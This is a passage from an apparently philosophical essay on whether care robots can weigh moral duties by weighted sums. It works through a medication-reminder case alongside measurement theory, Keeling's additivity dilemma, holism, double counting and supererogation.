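$$V(\text{Notify}) = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, \qquad V(\text{Accept}) = -1 - 1 + 4 = 2.$$

Accept wins 2 to 1, where Notify won 1 to 0 before.

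The second team could restore the old verdict here by lowering the weight of autonomy below 4/5, but no change of weights would restore all the old verdicts. Consider two conflicts between autonomy and non-maleficence, with autonomy weighted at $w$ and non-maleficence at 1. In the first, respecting the patient's wishes raises autonomy from −1 to +1 and lowers non-maleficence from +1 to −1. Respecting them scores higher than overriding them if $w > 1$, on either labelling. In the second, the loss on non-maleficence is the same, but autonomy rises from +1 to the top of the scale. Respecting the patient's wishes now scores higher if $w > 2$ on the old labels, but if $w > 2/3$ on the new ones. With the old labels, a weight of 1.5 therefore favors respecting the patient's wishes in the first conflict and overriding them in the second. No weight gives both verdicts on the new labels, because any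 weight above 1 is also above 2/3.

A defender can reply that the steps are at least roughly equal. Stevens himself allowed some latitude, since averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results and the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply his classification ignore old criticisms of it and later developments in data analysis. In the reminder case with equal weights, Notify wins unless the top label exceeds 3, which would make the step from +1 to the top more than twice as long as the step from 0 to +1. But whether a fully autonomous refusal is that much weightier than a partly autonomous one is a moral question, and the designer has to answer it before he can rely on the total. A psychologist who averages ratings can check whether the averages predict anything,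 but the designer has no comparable check unless he already knows some of the right verdicts.

### Ranges and swing weighting

Even if a scale has equal steps, a single weight works across settings only if the ends of the scale stay fixed. On the Andersons' scale, +2 means maximal satisfaction of a duty, and the most a robot can do for a patient varies from place to place. On a diabetic ward, +2 for beneficence might mean getting a patient her insulin. In a home for healthy retirees, it might mean a vitamin tablet. If beneficence and autonomy both have a weight of 1, a gain of 2 units of beneficence makes up for a loss of 2 units of autonomy in either place. A robot that rightly presses a reluctant patient to take insulin would then press a retiree just as hard to take the vitamin. To avoid this, the designer must either use one scale for both places, on which the vitamin scores close to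 0, or give beneficence a much smaller weight in the retirement home.

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, often set the ends of each attribute's scale at the worst and best outcomes in the decision at hand. Fischer (1995) explains that an attribute's weight should then grow with the range between those outcomes, other things being equal.

Their standard remedy is swing weighting, which belongs to the tradition of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst describes an imaginary option at the worst level on every attribute and asks which single attribute the person would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the number of units in the swing to get a weight per unit.

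In the reminder case, autonomy ranges over 3 units, from −1 to +2, and the other two duties range over 2 units each. Suppose a hospital panel gives the autonomy swing 100 points, the non-maleficence swing 60 and the beneficence swing 50. The weights per unit are then about 33, 30 and 25. The robot calls the nurse because Notify earns 110 points for having the better score on non-maleficence and beneficence, while Accept earns 100 for having the better score on autonomy.

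Suppose the panel gave the same three numbers in answer to a vaguer question about how important each duty is, and the designer used them directly as weights on the scores. Notify would total 60 + 50 − 100 = 10 and Accept would total −60 − 50 + 200 = 90, so the robot would not call the nurse. Here the panel's numbers are applied to single units of each score instead of whole swings.

Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory make this mistake and set weights by importance alone. In Fischer's two experiments, weights that people gave as direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of outcomes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that subjects adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both of the methods it tested. *An investigation of the range sensitivity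 of attribute weight* found swing weights and trade-off weights significantly more sensitive to range than direct ratios or the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method built on pairwise comparisons. A designer who surveys ethicists on how important autonomy is in general should therefore expect numbers that the formula can't properly use.

Swing weighting gives the panel a clear question, which the panel must still answer using its own judgment. When there are only two actions, this is little more than asking the panel which one it prefers, because each action is at one end of every range. By rating the swings at 60 and 50 against 100, the panel has in effect already judged Notify to be better. The method becomes useful when the same weights can be applied to cases the panel hasn't considered, which requires the scores to have equal steps.

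### Building the numbers from a ranking

We can get equal steps without assuming them. Physicists can measure length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting them, but violations of autonomy cannot be joined this way. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated a similar difficulty about sensations, and according to Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, a majority declared in 1940 that fundamental measurement was impossible in psychology because psychologists had no operation like joining rods. The economist Gérard Debreu (1960) and then R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964) developed additive conjoint measurement, which needs no such operation, only a ranking of options that vary in at least two respects.

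Take harm and autonomy, and choose a small difference in harm as the standard, such as the difference between a day of stomach pain and no pain. Start from a low level of respect for the patient's wishes and find the higher level that would exactly make up for the stomach pain. Then find the level above that one which would make up for the same pain again, and so on. If $x_0$ is the outcome with pain, $x_1$ the outcome without it, and $y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots$ the successive levels of respect, each new level satisfies

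$$(x_0, y_k) \sim (x_1, y_{k-1}),$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". The steps from $y_0$ to $y_1$ and from $y_1$ to $y_2$ are equal because each one balances the same pain. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this a standard sequence, and it takes the place of the row of rods.

The main theorem states when such a construction works. It concerns additive values, which are numbers for the levels of each attribute such that one option ranks at least as high as another exactly when its numbers have at least as large a sum. For two attributes, Narens and Luce list conditions that together guarantee additive values:

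- weak ordering: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other, and the comparisons are transitive
- independence: if two options are at the same level on one attribute, it makes no difference to their ranking which level that is
- cancellation: if $(a, r) \sim (c, q)$ and $(c, p) \sim (b, r)$, then $(a, p) \sim (b, q)$
- solvability: for any change on one attribute, some level of the other exactly makes up for it
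- the Archimedean condition: enough small steps of equal size will eventually exceed any difference, however large

Any ranking that comes from summing values on the two attributes must satisfy the cancellation condition. If $f$ and $g$ are those values, the first two equivalences give $f(a) + g(r) = f(c) + g(q)$ and $f(c) + g(p) = f(b) + g(r)$. Adding the equations and cancelling $f(c)$ and $g(r)$ leaves $f(a) + g(p) = f(b) + g(q)$, which is the equivalence the condition requires.

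Each of these conditions can be disputed for duties. Weak ordering rules out pairs of actions that can't be compared exactly. Someone who thinks that no number of small kindnesses could make up for a killing rejects the Archimedean condition. Independence fails for the many people who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. It would fail for duties if the force of one consideration depended on which others were present. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes, and would fix the wine example by adding an attribute for how well the food and wine go together.

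When the conditions hold, the values are almost unique. One can choose a zero point for each attribute and a single unit for all of them, and everything else follows. Any other set of additive values has the form

$$v_i' = \alpha v_i + \beta_i, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

with the same $\alpha$ for every attribute. It therefore makes sense to say that one difference in autonomy counts 1.5 times as much as one difference in harm, because that ratio comes out the same whichever zero points and unit one chooses. The theorem supplies the value $v_i$ as a single number, which in the weighted-sum model is the product $w_i s_i$. How to split the product into a weight and a score is a matter of convention, like the choice between a scale that ends at 2 and one that ends at 4.

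Five whole-number scores don't satisfy solvability, because the level that would exactly make up for a given harm may fall between +1 and +2. Gonzales notes that the standard theorems exclude discrete variables for this reason. *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* reports that if only one of two attributes is solvable, additive values in general require an endless series of ever longer cancellation conditions. Uniqueness is also a problem, and *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies it for attributes with finitely many levels.

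Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example in which someone compares five rods and a few joined pairs of them, but can't make copies of a standard rod. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit every comparison, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. In the first set, the second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth together (35 each). In the second set, the second and third together are longer, 33 to 32. Two designers could likewise choose weights that fit all the verdicts they have collected and still build robots that disagree about the next patient.

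Even a perfect fit would not prove that moral reasons combine by addition. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that any ranking a sum can represent can also be represented by a product, since replacing each value $v_i$ with $e^{v_i}$ turns addition into multiplication and leaves the order unchanged.

### Consistency as a test

The theorem takes the ranking as an input. The consultant's preferences between offices are his own, so he needs only numbers that summarise them. A designer who wants to know whether to call the nurse needs more than that, because the ranking of Notify and Accept is in dispute. A care-home manager who ranked every action by how much money it saves and how little it bothers the staff could satisfy all the conditions, but the resulting values would give nobody a reason to share her priorities.

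The best reply is that people's judgements can fail a test of consistency across cases. Suppose a nurse chooses Accept in the reminder case. In a second case only harm and autonomy are at stake, and Notify scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while Accept scores the reverse. A third case has the same scores, with benefit in place of harm. She chooses Notify in both, which implies that non-maleficence and beneficence each weigh more than autonomy. Two-thirds of their combined weight must then be more than 4/3 of autonomy's weight. But her verdict in the reminder case implies that autonomy weighs more than two-thirds of their combined weight. No positive weights fit all three verdicts, so she has to give something up, and working out what to give up might well improve her judgement.

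She can keep all three verdicts, though, if she changes a score. If she gives a fully autonomous refusal +4 instead of +2, weights of 1 for autonomy and 1.1 for each of the other duties reproduce her choices. The test applies to the verdicts, scores and weights together, so someone who is free to stretch the scale can often pass it without changing a verdict. The test has more force when she has fixed the scores beforehand for independent reasons.

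Outside ethics, additive values can summarise people's judgements well even when those judgements are inconsistent. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed people about their choices between vehicle technologies. The answers were often inconsistent, but the additive values inferred from them reproduced the choices with fairly small error. Such a summary might help a nurse notice a verdict that doesn't fit with her others. But the designer who chose 1.2 and the designer who chose 1.5 can both be consistent, so testing for consistency can't show which number is right.

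### Weights, probabilities and credences

Weights differ from probabilities, even when a designer scales the weights to sum to 1. That scaling is only for convenience, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no verdict. Probability, however, is on the Stanford Encyclopedia's list of "absolute" scales, on which any change to the numbers loses information. Evidence can also test a probability in a way that it can't test a weight. If a robot assigns a 20% chance that a missed dose will cause harm, the records of a thousand missed doses can show that the figure is wrong, but they can't show how much harm matters compared with autonomy.

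Confusing a duty's weight with an action's score on that duty can make a robot choose wrongly. In the reminder case, the non-maleficence scores of +1 and −1 already reflect how likely the missed dose is to do harm. If new evidence halves that likelihood, the scores shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, and with equal weights the two actions tie at 0.5. A designer could get the same tie by halving the weight of non-maleficence and leaving the scores alone. But the robot would then use the lower weight in its next case, where the harm may be certain, and would count that harm at half its proper value.

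Some philosophers assign credences, or degrees of confidence, to moral theories. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses a framework in which $t(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ according to theory $t$, and $c(t)$ is the credence in that theory, with the credences summing to 1. One common rule picks the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness, $\sum_t c(t)\,t(a)$. This sum has the same form as the weighted sum of duties, but the multipliers have a different meaning. Someone certain that Ross was right has a credence of 1 in his theory and still has to weigh promises against harms within it. An outweighed duty is still a genuine consideration, unlike a theory with a credence of 0.1, which is probably false.

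Szabo and Modgil mainly use credences to represent the share of a group that supports each theory, and they argue that these credences should change with circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

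This seems to put the adjustment in the wrong place. A slow processor is a good reason to distrust the robot's forecast but no evidence against utilitarianism, and one could express that distrust in the probabilities of the outcomes instead. The adjustment also has the odd consequence that one action can score higher than another on every theory and still lose overall. Szabo and Modgil prove this for a broad class of rules and defend it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose utilitarianism rates action A at 10 and action B at 9, and a rule-based theory rates them at 2 and 1. If the credences are 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.5 and 0.5 for B, then A totals 2.8 and B totals 5. A model of duties whose weights varied from action to action would have the same problem. A model with one fixed set of positive weights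 avoids it, because an action that scores higher on every duty always has the higher total.

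## Whether duties add up

Fixed weights also commit the weighted-sum model to additivity, the claim that the total case for an action is a sum of separate contributions. Duty $i$ contributes $w_i s_i(a)$ regardless of the other duties. If one unit of autonomy adds 1.5 to an action's total when little else is at stake, it also adds 1.5 when someone's life is at stake.

The claim that duties add up is stronger than the claim that they compete. A promise can count for an act and a harm against it, and one can outweigh the other, even if their strengths never add. On one reading of Ross, the strongest single duty decides, so duties compete without adding. Someone else might think that two duties of strengths 4 and 3 support each other but have a combined strength of 6 instead of 7.

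Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* explains that additivity requires reasons to be separable. Whether something is a reason, and how much it weighs, must not depend on which other reasons are present or how much they weigh. This resembles the independence condition in conjoint measurement. Designers rely on separability whenever they work out a weight from cases involving only harm and autonomy and then use it in more complicated cases.

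### Contrasting cases

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels did this in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In one case, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, a man who came to drown his cousin finds him already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems to behave worse, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either.

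Kagan (1988) objected to arguments of this kind in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thought they assume that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. He thought this rested on a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of its features' contributions. If killing were worse than letting die only in combination with some other feature, there would be no moral difference between a killing and a letting die that both lacked that feature, and Rachels's conclusion about euthanasia would not follow.

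The weighted-sum model makes the assumption that Kagan criticised, at least about totals. Changing a score by one unit always changes the total by the duty's weight, whatever the other scores are. The verdict may stay the same, because the other duties may already determine it. For example, both drownings are wrong even if killing makes one somewhat worse. Rachels therefore needs the judgement that neither is worse, not just that both are wrong.

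Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view that he takes from Graham Oddie and attributes to Kant, and that seems to conflict with additivity. On this view, happiness is better than unhappiness in a virtuous person but worse in a vicious one. Suppose we score virtue and happiness at +1 when present and −1 when absent. Making someone happy then adds twice the weight of happiness to the total, whether or not the person is virtuous, so no pair of weights can make happiness an improvement in one case and a loss in the other.

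Brown replies that the trouble comes from a naive version of additivity, on which the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values. This version is absurd even for a single fact. Since "X and X" means the same as "X", the value of X would have to be twice itself, and so every fact would have a value of zero. Brown's corrected version avoids counting anything twice:

$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(\text{not-}X \text{ or } Y).$$

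The last term is the part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X. This definition makes Kant's view additive, along with almost any other evaluation of complete situations. But the correction works by giving values to statements such as "she is not virtuous, or she is happy", which nobody would put on a list of duties.

Ross's duty of justice provides a more practical answer, because it concerns whether people's happiness fits their merits. A designer can add a third score, +1 if happiness matches virtue and −1 if it doesn't, and give it a weight of 2, with happiness weighted at 1. Happiness then raises the total by 6 for a virtuous person and lowers it by 2 for a vicious one. A sum can therefore represent an interaction between two factors if it includes an entry for that interaction. Each new entry needs its own weight, though, and seven duties form 21 pairs that might need an entry.

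### Conditions and modifiers

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of holism, thinks such interactions are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* defines holism as the view that a feature can be a reason in one context and a stronger, weaker or opposite reason in another, or no reason at all. Atomism is the view that a feature has the same force in every context. A promise is usually a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it. A person's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating people, their enjoyment seems to be a reason not to help.

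Even some holists reject the example about humiliation. One could say that the bully's pleasure still counts in favour of helping but that the victim's suffering outweighs it. The coerced promise is harder to explain this way, since it doesn't seem to give even a weak reason to keep it.

Holists distinguish conditions, which determine whether something is a reason at all, from modifiers, which change how strong a reason is. For example, a coerced promise would give you no reason to keep it. As for modifiers, on Dancy's view a person's need for help gives you more reason to help if nobody else is around, and less if the need is the person's own fault.

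The weighted-sum model can handle many conditions through its scores. A designer can score a coerced promise at 0 for fidelity without changing fidelity's weight. In the reminder case, the +2 for Accept assumes that the patient is free of outside pressure. If the patient's son had bullied her into refusing, and this left her refusal with no authority, both autonomy scores would be 0. With the other weights at 1, Notify would then beat Accept by 2 to −2, whatever the weight of autonomy. An atomist could accept this and say that the duty was always only to respect free refusals.

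Modifiers are harder to accommodate because they multiply a reason's strength instead of adding to it. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, considers a man who can save either his wife or two strangers. Most people think he may save his wife. Tucker argues that the marriage amplifies his reason to care about her life. The rival explanation is that the marriage gives him a second reason, which he adds to the value of her life. Tucker finds this comically awkward, because the man would have to think he could leave his wife to die if he weren't also losing his marriage.

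Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers. If each life counts for 1, doubling the weight of his wife's life and adding 1 for the marriage both give 2, which ties with the strangers. Now suppose he can only cure headaches, each worth 0.01. Doubling would allow him to cure his wife's headache instead of two strangers' headaches. Adding 1 would make her headache count for 1.01, more than the headaches of 100 strangers. A designer who treats a modifier, such as the marriage, as an extra duty could therefore get the right verdict about saving lives but a silly one about curing headaches.

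Holism is still compatible with addition. Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, notes that people weigh slightly less when the Moon is overhead, yet the weight of several people on a scale is always the sum of their individual weights. He reads Ross as an atomist, for whom each instance of a duty carries the same weight in all circumstances, but this fits poorly with Ross's remark that how incumbent a duty is depends on the circumstances. Holism threatens only the model's fixed weight, since the scores can already vary from case to case.

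### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling argues that additive models fail even where no reason changes the strength of another. Suppose two factors bear on whether to do something. Each has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. With a strict threshold, one ought to act if the total is above 0. With a weak threshold, a total of exactly 0 is enough.

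In a disjunctive case, one ought to act if at least one of the factors is present. A shopper who still needs baked beans and a purple scarf should go into a shop that sells either. In a conjunctive case, one ought to act only if both factors are present. Someone who wants a plant that needs little watering and flowers in summer should buy a plant only if it does both. If both weights are 1, the totals are the same in the two cases:

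| Factors present | Total | Go into the shop? | Buy the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only one | 0 | Yes | No |
| Neither | −2 | No | No |

The strict threshold gives the right answers only about the plant, and the weak threshold only about the shop. Changing the weights doesn't help. To fit the shop with a strict threshold, both $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_2 - w_1$ would have to be above 0, and to fit the plant with a weak threshold, both would have to be below 0. Neither is possible, because the two differences sum to 0. Keeling uses "ought" for what is permitted, and the weighted-sum model permits either of two tied actions, so the model has a weak threshold and gets the plant wrong.

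One could use a different threshold for each kind of case, but something would have to determine which threshold applies. The fact that a case is conjunctive can't determine this, since "conjunctive" just means that acting is right only when both factors are present. Appealing to judgement doesn't help much either. Ross used judgement to detect which side was weightier, but here the two sides are exactly equal, so judgement would have to make the act right or wrong. If the judgement follows a principle, that principle could determine the verdict without it, and if it doesn't, the verdict is arbitrary.

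Imprecise weights lead to the same problem. Suppose each weight lies between 0.5 and 1. With only one factor present, the total could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. A rule that requires a positive total for every possible pair of weights fits the plant but not the shop, and a rule that requires it for at least one pair fits the shop but not the plant.

Background reasons might shift the balance point. Keeling's theorem allows for such reasons if they cancel each other out, and he sees no obvious sign that they fail to do so in his examples, but he doesn't claim that the theorem holds when they are unbalanced. He also considers adding a constant to the total. With both weights at 1, a constant of −1 gives the right answers about the plant and a constant of +1 gives the right answers about the shop. No single constant works for both, and Keeling objects that such a constant corresponds to nothing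 people notice when they deliberate.

That is a good objection to a constant, but ordinary background reasons vary from case to case, and people do notice them. A plant costs money, whereas going into a shop one is already passing takes only a minute. An absent factor can be scored at 0, as it is on the Andersons' scale when an action has no effect on a duty. If the plant's price counts 1.5 against buying it, the total is −0.5 with one attractive feature and 0.5 with both. If the minute in the shop counts 0.5 against going in, the total is −0.5 with neither item on sale, 0.5 with one and 1.5 with both. One formula with one threshold now gives the right answer in all these cases. Keeling shows that scoring absent factors at 0 isn't enough, since two weights that are each too small to exceed 0 cannot exceed it together. The formula works for the plant because it also counts the price, which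 is an ordinary reason against buying.

Keeling's hardest pair of cases involves honesty and justice, which some philosophers consider basic reasons. In the first case, a witness should affirm that a defendant plotted against the state only if doing so would be both honest and just, because the state may be illegitimate. In the second, an examiner accidentally reveals that he swapped the marks of two friends with the same name, giving one the high mark that belongs to the other. Either honesty or justice alone would be reason enough for her to tell her disappointed friend.

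The scale from −2 to +2 can represent both cases with equal weights. An affirmation that is honest but unjust satisfies one duty and seriously violates another, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1, while one that is both honest and just scores 1 + 1 = 2. Telling the friend about the marks violates neither duty. If it satisfied the duty of honesty and had no bearing on justice, it would score 1 + 0 = 1, which is still enough.

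Keeling's dilemma is therefore much more damaging to a model with two-valued factors than to one with graded scores and a complete list of reasons. But a complete list is hard to produce. A care robot with only the three duties of the reminder case, for example, has no duty under which to count its promise to the patient not to call the nurse.

### Counting the same thing twice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that everyone rejects the view that reasons always add, because of two kinds of counterexample. One comes from the logician John Horty. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose heat alone would make the run worse by 3 and rain alone by 2. Those add up to 5, but both together would make the run worse by only 1.

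The usual reply is that heat and rain are derivative reasons. They count against running only because they make it miserable, so we should count the misery and leave out its causes. Cullity gives a similar example about a man whose wife has gone into labour. He could say that he should drive her to the hospital because she is in labour, because the hospital is a safe place to give birth, or because she is relying on him for transport. Each is a good answer, but adding them up would exaggerate the case for going, because they all derive from the fact that driving there is the most convenient way to ensure a safe birth.

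The other kind of counterexample involves reasons that overlap, even though neither derives from the other. One reason not to shoot someone is that it would cause pain, and another is that it would cause severe pain. Adding these two reasons counts some of the pain twice. Tucker compares this to weighing a phone and then adding the weight of its processor. When the overlap is partial, we can add the parts and subtract what they share. The top 60% and the bottom 60% of a phone share the middle 20%, so the whole is 60 + 60 − 20 = 100%.

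The reminder case may contain the same mistake. Non-maleficence and beneficence both give Notify +1 and Accept −1. If the harm is that the patient gets worse without the dose, and the benefit is that she avoids getting worse with it, both scores describe the same effect. Dropping one of the two duties and keeping the remaining weights at 1 gives

$$V(\text{Notify}) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad V(\text{Accept}) = -1 + 2 = 1.$$

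Accept now has the higher score. The weight of autonomy at which the verdict changes falls from 4/3 to 2/3, so the designers who chose 1.2 and 1.5 both build robots that do not contact the nurse. Their different weights led to different verdicts before only because both designers had counted the dose twice.

The overlap might also be partial. Perhaps the medicine prevents an infection and also helps the patient sleep, so the two duties together should count for 1.5 instead of 2. With equal weights, both actions then total 0.5. Notify therefore scores higher if there is no overlap, Accept scores higher if the overlap is complete, and the two tie if it is halfway.

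A designer can't correct this double counting in every case by lowering the weights. Halving the weights of non-maleficence and beneficence would give the right total when both are scored for the same effect, but it would count each at half its value when one patient faces a harm and another could gain a different benefit. The designer has to adjust the scores case by case. Ross's derived duties create a similar risk. As McNaughton showed, the duty not to lie rests on fidelity and non-maleficence, so a designer who adds truthfulness as a separate duty counts every lie again.

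### Restricted Addition and a fixed list

Tucker defends a version of additivity that allows for these counterexamples. The principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Restricted Addition, is roughly that fundamental reasons add if they don't overlap and all conditions and modifiers stay fixed. Tucker distinguishes a reason's default weight, which it has apart from any context, from its embedded weight, which includes the context's effects, and holds that only embedded weights add.

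Tucker illustrates this with benefits to two people, Bert and Ernie. When an action can benefit only one of them, the benefit weighs 10. When it can benefit both, the total is 18 rather than 20, as might happen if each extra beneficiary mattered a little less. Tucker says the weights still add up, because each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9.

Dalia Drai objects that anyone could escape any counterexample by inventing the right modifiers after seeing the total. Tucker replies that a modifier has to work systematically. If benefits weaken each other in this case, they should do so in many others, and a bad proposal will have implausible results there. The reply is fair, but it means that additivity alone predicts very little, since a total of 18 could be 9 + 9 or 10 + 8. Most of the theory's content comes from its account of the modifiers, which a list of duties with one weight each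 lacks.

A designer could satisfy part of Restricted Addition by assigning each effect to exactly one duty. Effects that leave the patient worse off than she is now could fall under non-maleficence, and those that leave her better off under beneficence. If a patient's refusal matters partly because patients usually know what is good for them, that part of its importance should count as welfare, and only the rest as autonomy.

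Modifiers are a harder problem because Restricted Addition holds them fixed, while a robot moves from one context to another. Suppose that a refusal has half its usual force when missing the dose would threaten the patient's life. The dose counts only once, under non-maleficence with a weight of 1, and scores +2 for Notify and −2 for Accept. The autonomy scores stay at −1 and +2. If autonomy keeps its ordinary weight of 1.5, Accept wins by 1 to 0.5. If its weight falls to 0.75, as it should on this view, Notify wins by 1.25 to −0.5. A robot with the correct weight for mild cases would therefore accept this patient's refusal and let her go without her medicine.

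The designer could keep the weight at 1.5 and halve the autonomy scores whenever a life is at risk. But the scores would no longer measure how far the robot respects the patient's wishes, and autonomy's contribution would depend on how much harm is at stake, which violates separability. The verdict would also depend on the halving rule, which needs as much justification as the weights do.

Dancy doubts that anyone could write down all such rules, because he thinks holism leads to particularism, the view that context affects reasons in too many ways for any finite set of principles to describe. Tucker disagrees. A phone's weight varies with gravity, but it depends on only a limited set of facts about the phone's surroundings, and he thinks the weight of a reason likewise depends on a limited set of conditions and modifiers. If Tucker is right, fixed weights could work for a robot that handles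 only routine medicines for clear-headed patients, where those conditions and modifiers hardly change. On a ward where a missed dose can kill, the same robot would need different weights, or a rule for changing them.

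## Whether one number per duty is enough

Even where one fixed set of weights works, requiring the action with the highest total is demanding. In the reminder case with equal weights, Notify scores 1 and Accept scores 0. If the formula is a standard of rightness, Notify is therefore obligatory and Accept is wrong, and this would be true even if Notify's total were only a thousandth of a point higher than Accept's. Both actions are permissible only if their totals are equal.

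### Ties and optional sacrifice

Most people think morality leaves more room than that, especially when doing the best thing would require a sacrifice. Suppose you can save a child from a burning building, but you will suffer severe burns if you do. It seems that you may either save the child or stand by. Philosophers call the rescue supererogatory, which means that it is permissible and morally better than something else you may do. A weighted sum makes both actions permissible only if the child's life and your burns count for exactly the same amount.

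Suppose the reasons for and against a heroic rescue of a child weigh 5 units each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the child hold a small dog, which you would save too. If the dog raises the case for the rescue to 5.001, the tie is broken and you must attempt the rescue. But hardly anyone thinks the dog turns optional heroism into a duty. Philosophers call such a small addition to one side "sweetening", and it would break a real tie. Ties also can't explain how common optional actions are. You could probably read, exercise or wash the dishes this evening without doing wrong, and it would be an odd coincidence if the reasons for all three were exactly equal.

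One could keep a single total for each action and permit any action above some baseline of decency, not just the one with the highest total. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, rejects this because of a case by Joe Horton. Two people are inside a collapsing building. You can save nobody, or you can save one or both and lose your arms either way. Saving nobody seems permissible, since saving anyone would mean losing your arms. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without losing anything more. But if saving nobody is above the baseline, saving one must be too, since it is no worse, so the model would permit saving only one.

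### Justifying and requiring weight

Joshua Gert proposed that each reason has two weights. Its justifying weight is its power to make an action permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make the alternatives wrong. An action is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of every alternative:

$$J(a) \ge R(b) \quad \text{for every alternative } b.$$

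The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these illustrative numbers for the burning building:

| Action | Main reason for it | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | Avoiding severe burns | 500 | 5 |
| Save the child | The child's life | 100 | 100 |

Standing by is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and saving the child is permissible because 100 is more than 5. If the dog adds 5 to both weights of the rescue, both actions are still permissible, because 500 is more than 105. But if lives add up, six children would have a requiring weight of 600, which is more than 500, and you would have to accept the burns.

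The single-weight model is the special case in which the two weights are always in the same proportion. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, describes a soldier who can save five others by jumping on a grenade. He gives the five lives a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 500, and the soldier's own life a justifying weight of 1,000 and a requiring weight of 0. Whether the requiring weight is 0 or the encyclopedia's 5 can determine whether a sacrifice is wrong. Someone who accepts severe burns to save a stranger's umbrella, with a justifying weight of perhaps 1, does wrong if avoiding the burns has a requiring weight of 5, but is merely foolish if it has a requiring weight of 0.

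Muñoz prefers to separate reasons from prerogatives, which can make an action permissible but never count towards its being the best or make another action wrong. His numbers for Horton's case are these:

| | Save nobody | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

His rule permits an action if its reasons and prerogatives together are at least as great as the reasons for each alternative. Saving nobody passes by 11 to 10, saving both passes easily, and saving one fails by 5 to 10. So saving one is wrong even though there is more reason to do it than to save nobody, which is permissible. Many philosophers assume that this can't happen, and Horton avoids it by holding that saving nobody is wrong if you are willing to make the sacrifice. Muñoz thinks we should expect it if permissibility depends on two factors. Adding each action's reasons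 and prerogatives into a single score wouldn't give the same verdicts. Saving nobody would score 11, saving one 5 and saving both 10, so a rule that requires the highest-scoring action would make saving nobody obligatory.

The two weights can also be applied to the reminder case. Accept does better than Notify by 3 units on autonomy, while Notify does better by 2 units on each of the other duties. Let both weights of non-maleficence and beneficence be 1, and let autonomy have justifying weight $j$ and requiring weight $r$. Then

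$$\text{Accept is permissible if } 3j \ge 4, \qquad \text{Notify is permissible if } 4 \ge 3r.$$

The earlier turning point of 4/3 now applies separately to autonomy's requiring weight and its justifying weight. If the requiring weight is 1.2 and the justifying weight is 1.5, both actions are permissible, and the two designers may each have been right about one of the weights.

That would settle their dispute, but it needs an argument. A difference between a reason's power to justify and its power to require is most plausible when the agent's own interests are at stake, because people may usually give up their own good for someone else's. The robot has no such interests at stake, and the patient's refusal is a claim on the robot rather than a loss to it. A free refusal may well have at least as much power to require as to justify.

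### Parity

The other repair keeps one weight per reason but denies that the two sides must be equal if neither is heavier. Chang (2002), in *Possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote an example that Chang based on one by Joseph Raz. In it, a career as a clarinettist seems neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. If the careers were equally good, adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary would make the music career better. It seems reasonable to deny that the raise would do this, in which case the careers aren't equally good.

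The notion of parity is somewhat elusive. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, discusses Gert's suggestion that we understand comparisons of value as judgements about what people ought to prefer. On this view, two careers are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them, and on a par if people may prefer either one.

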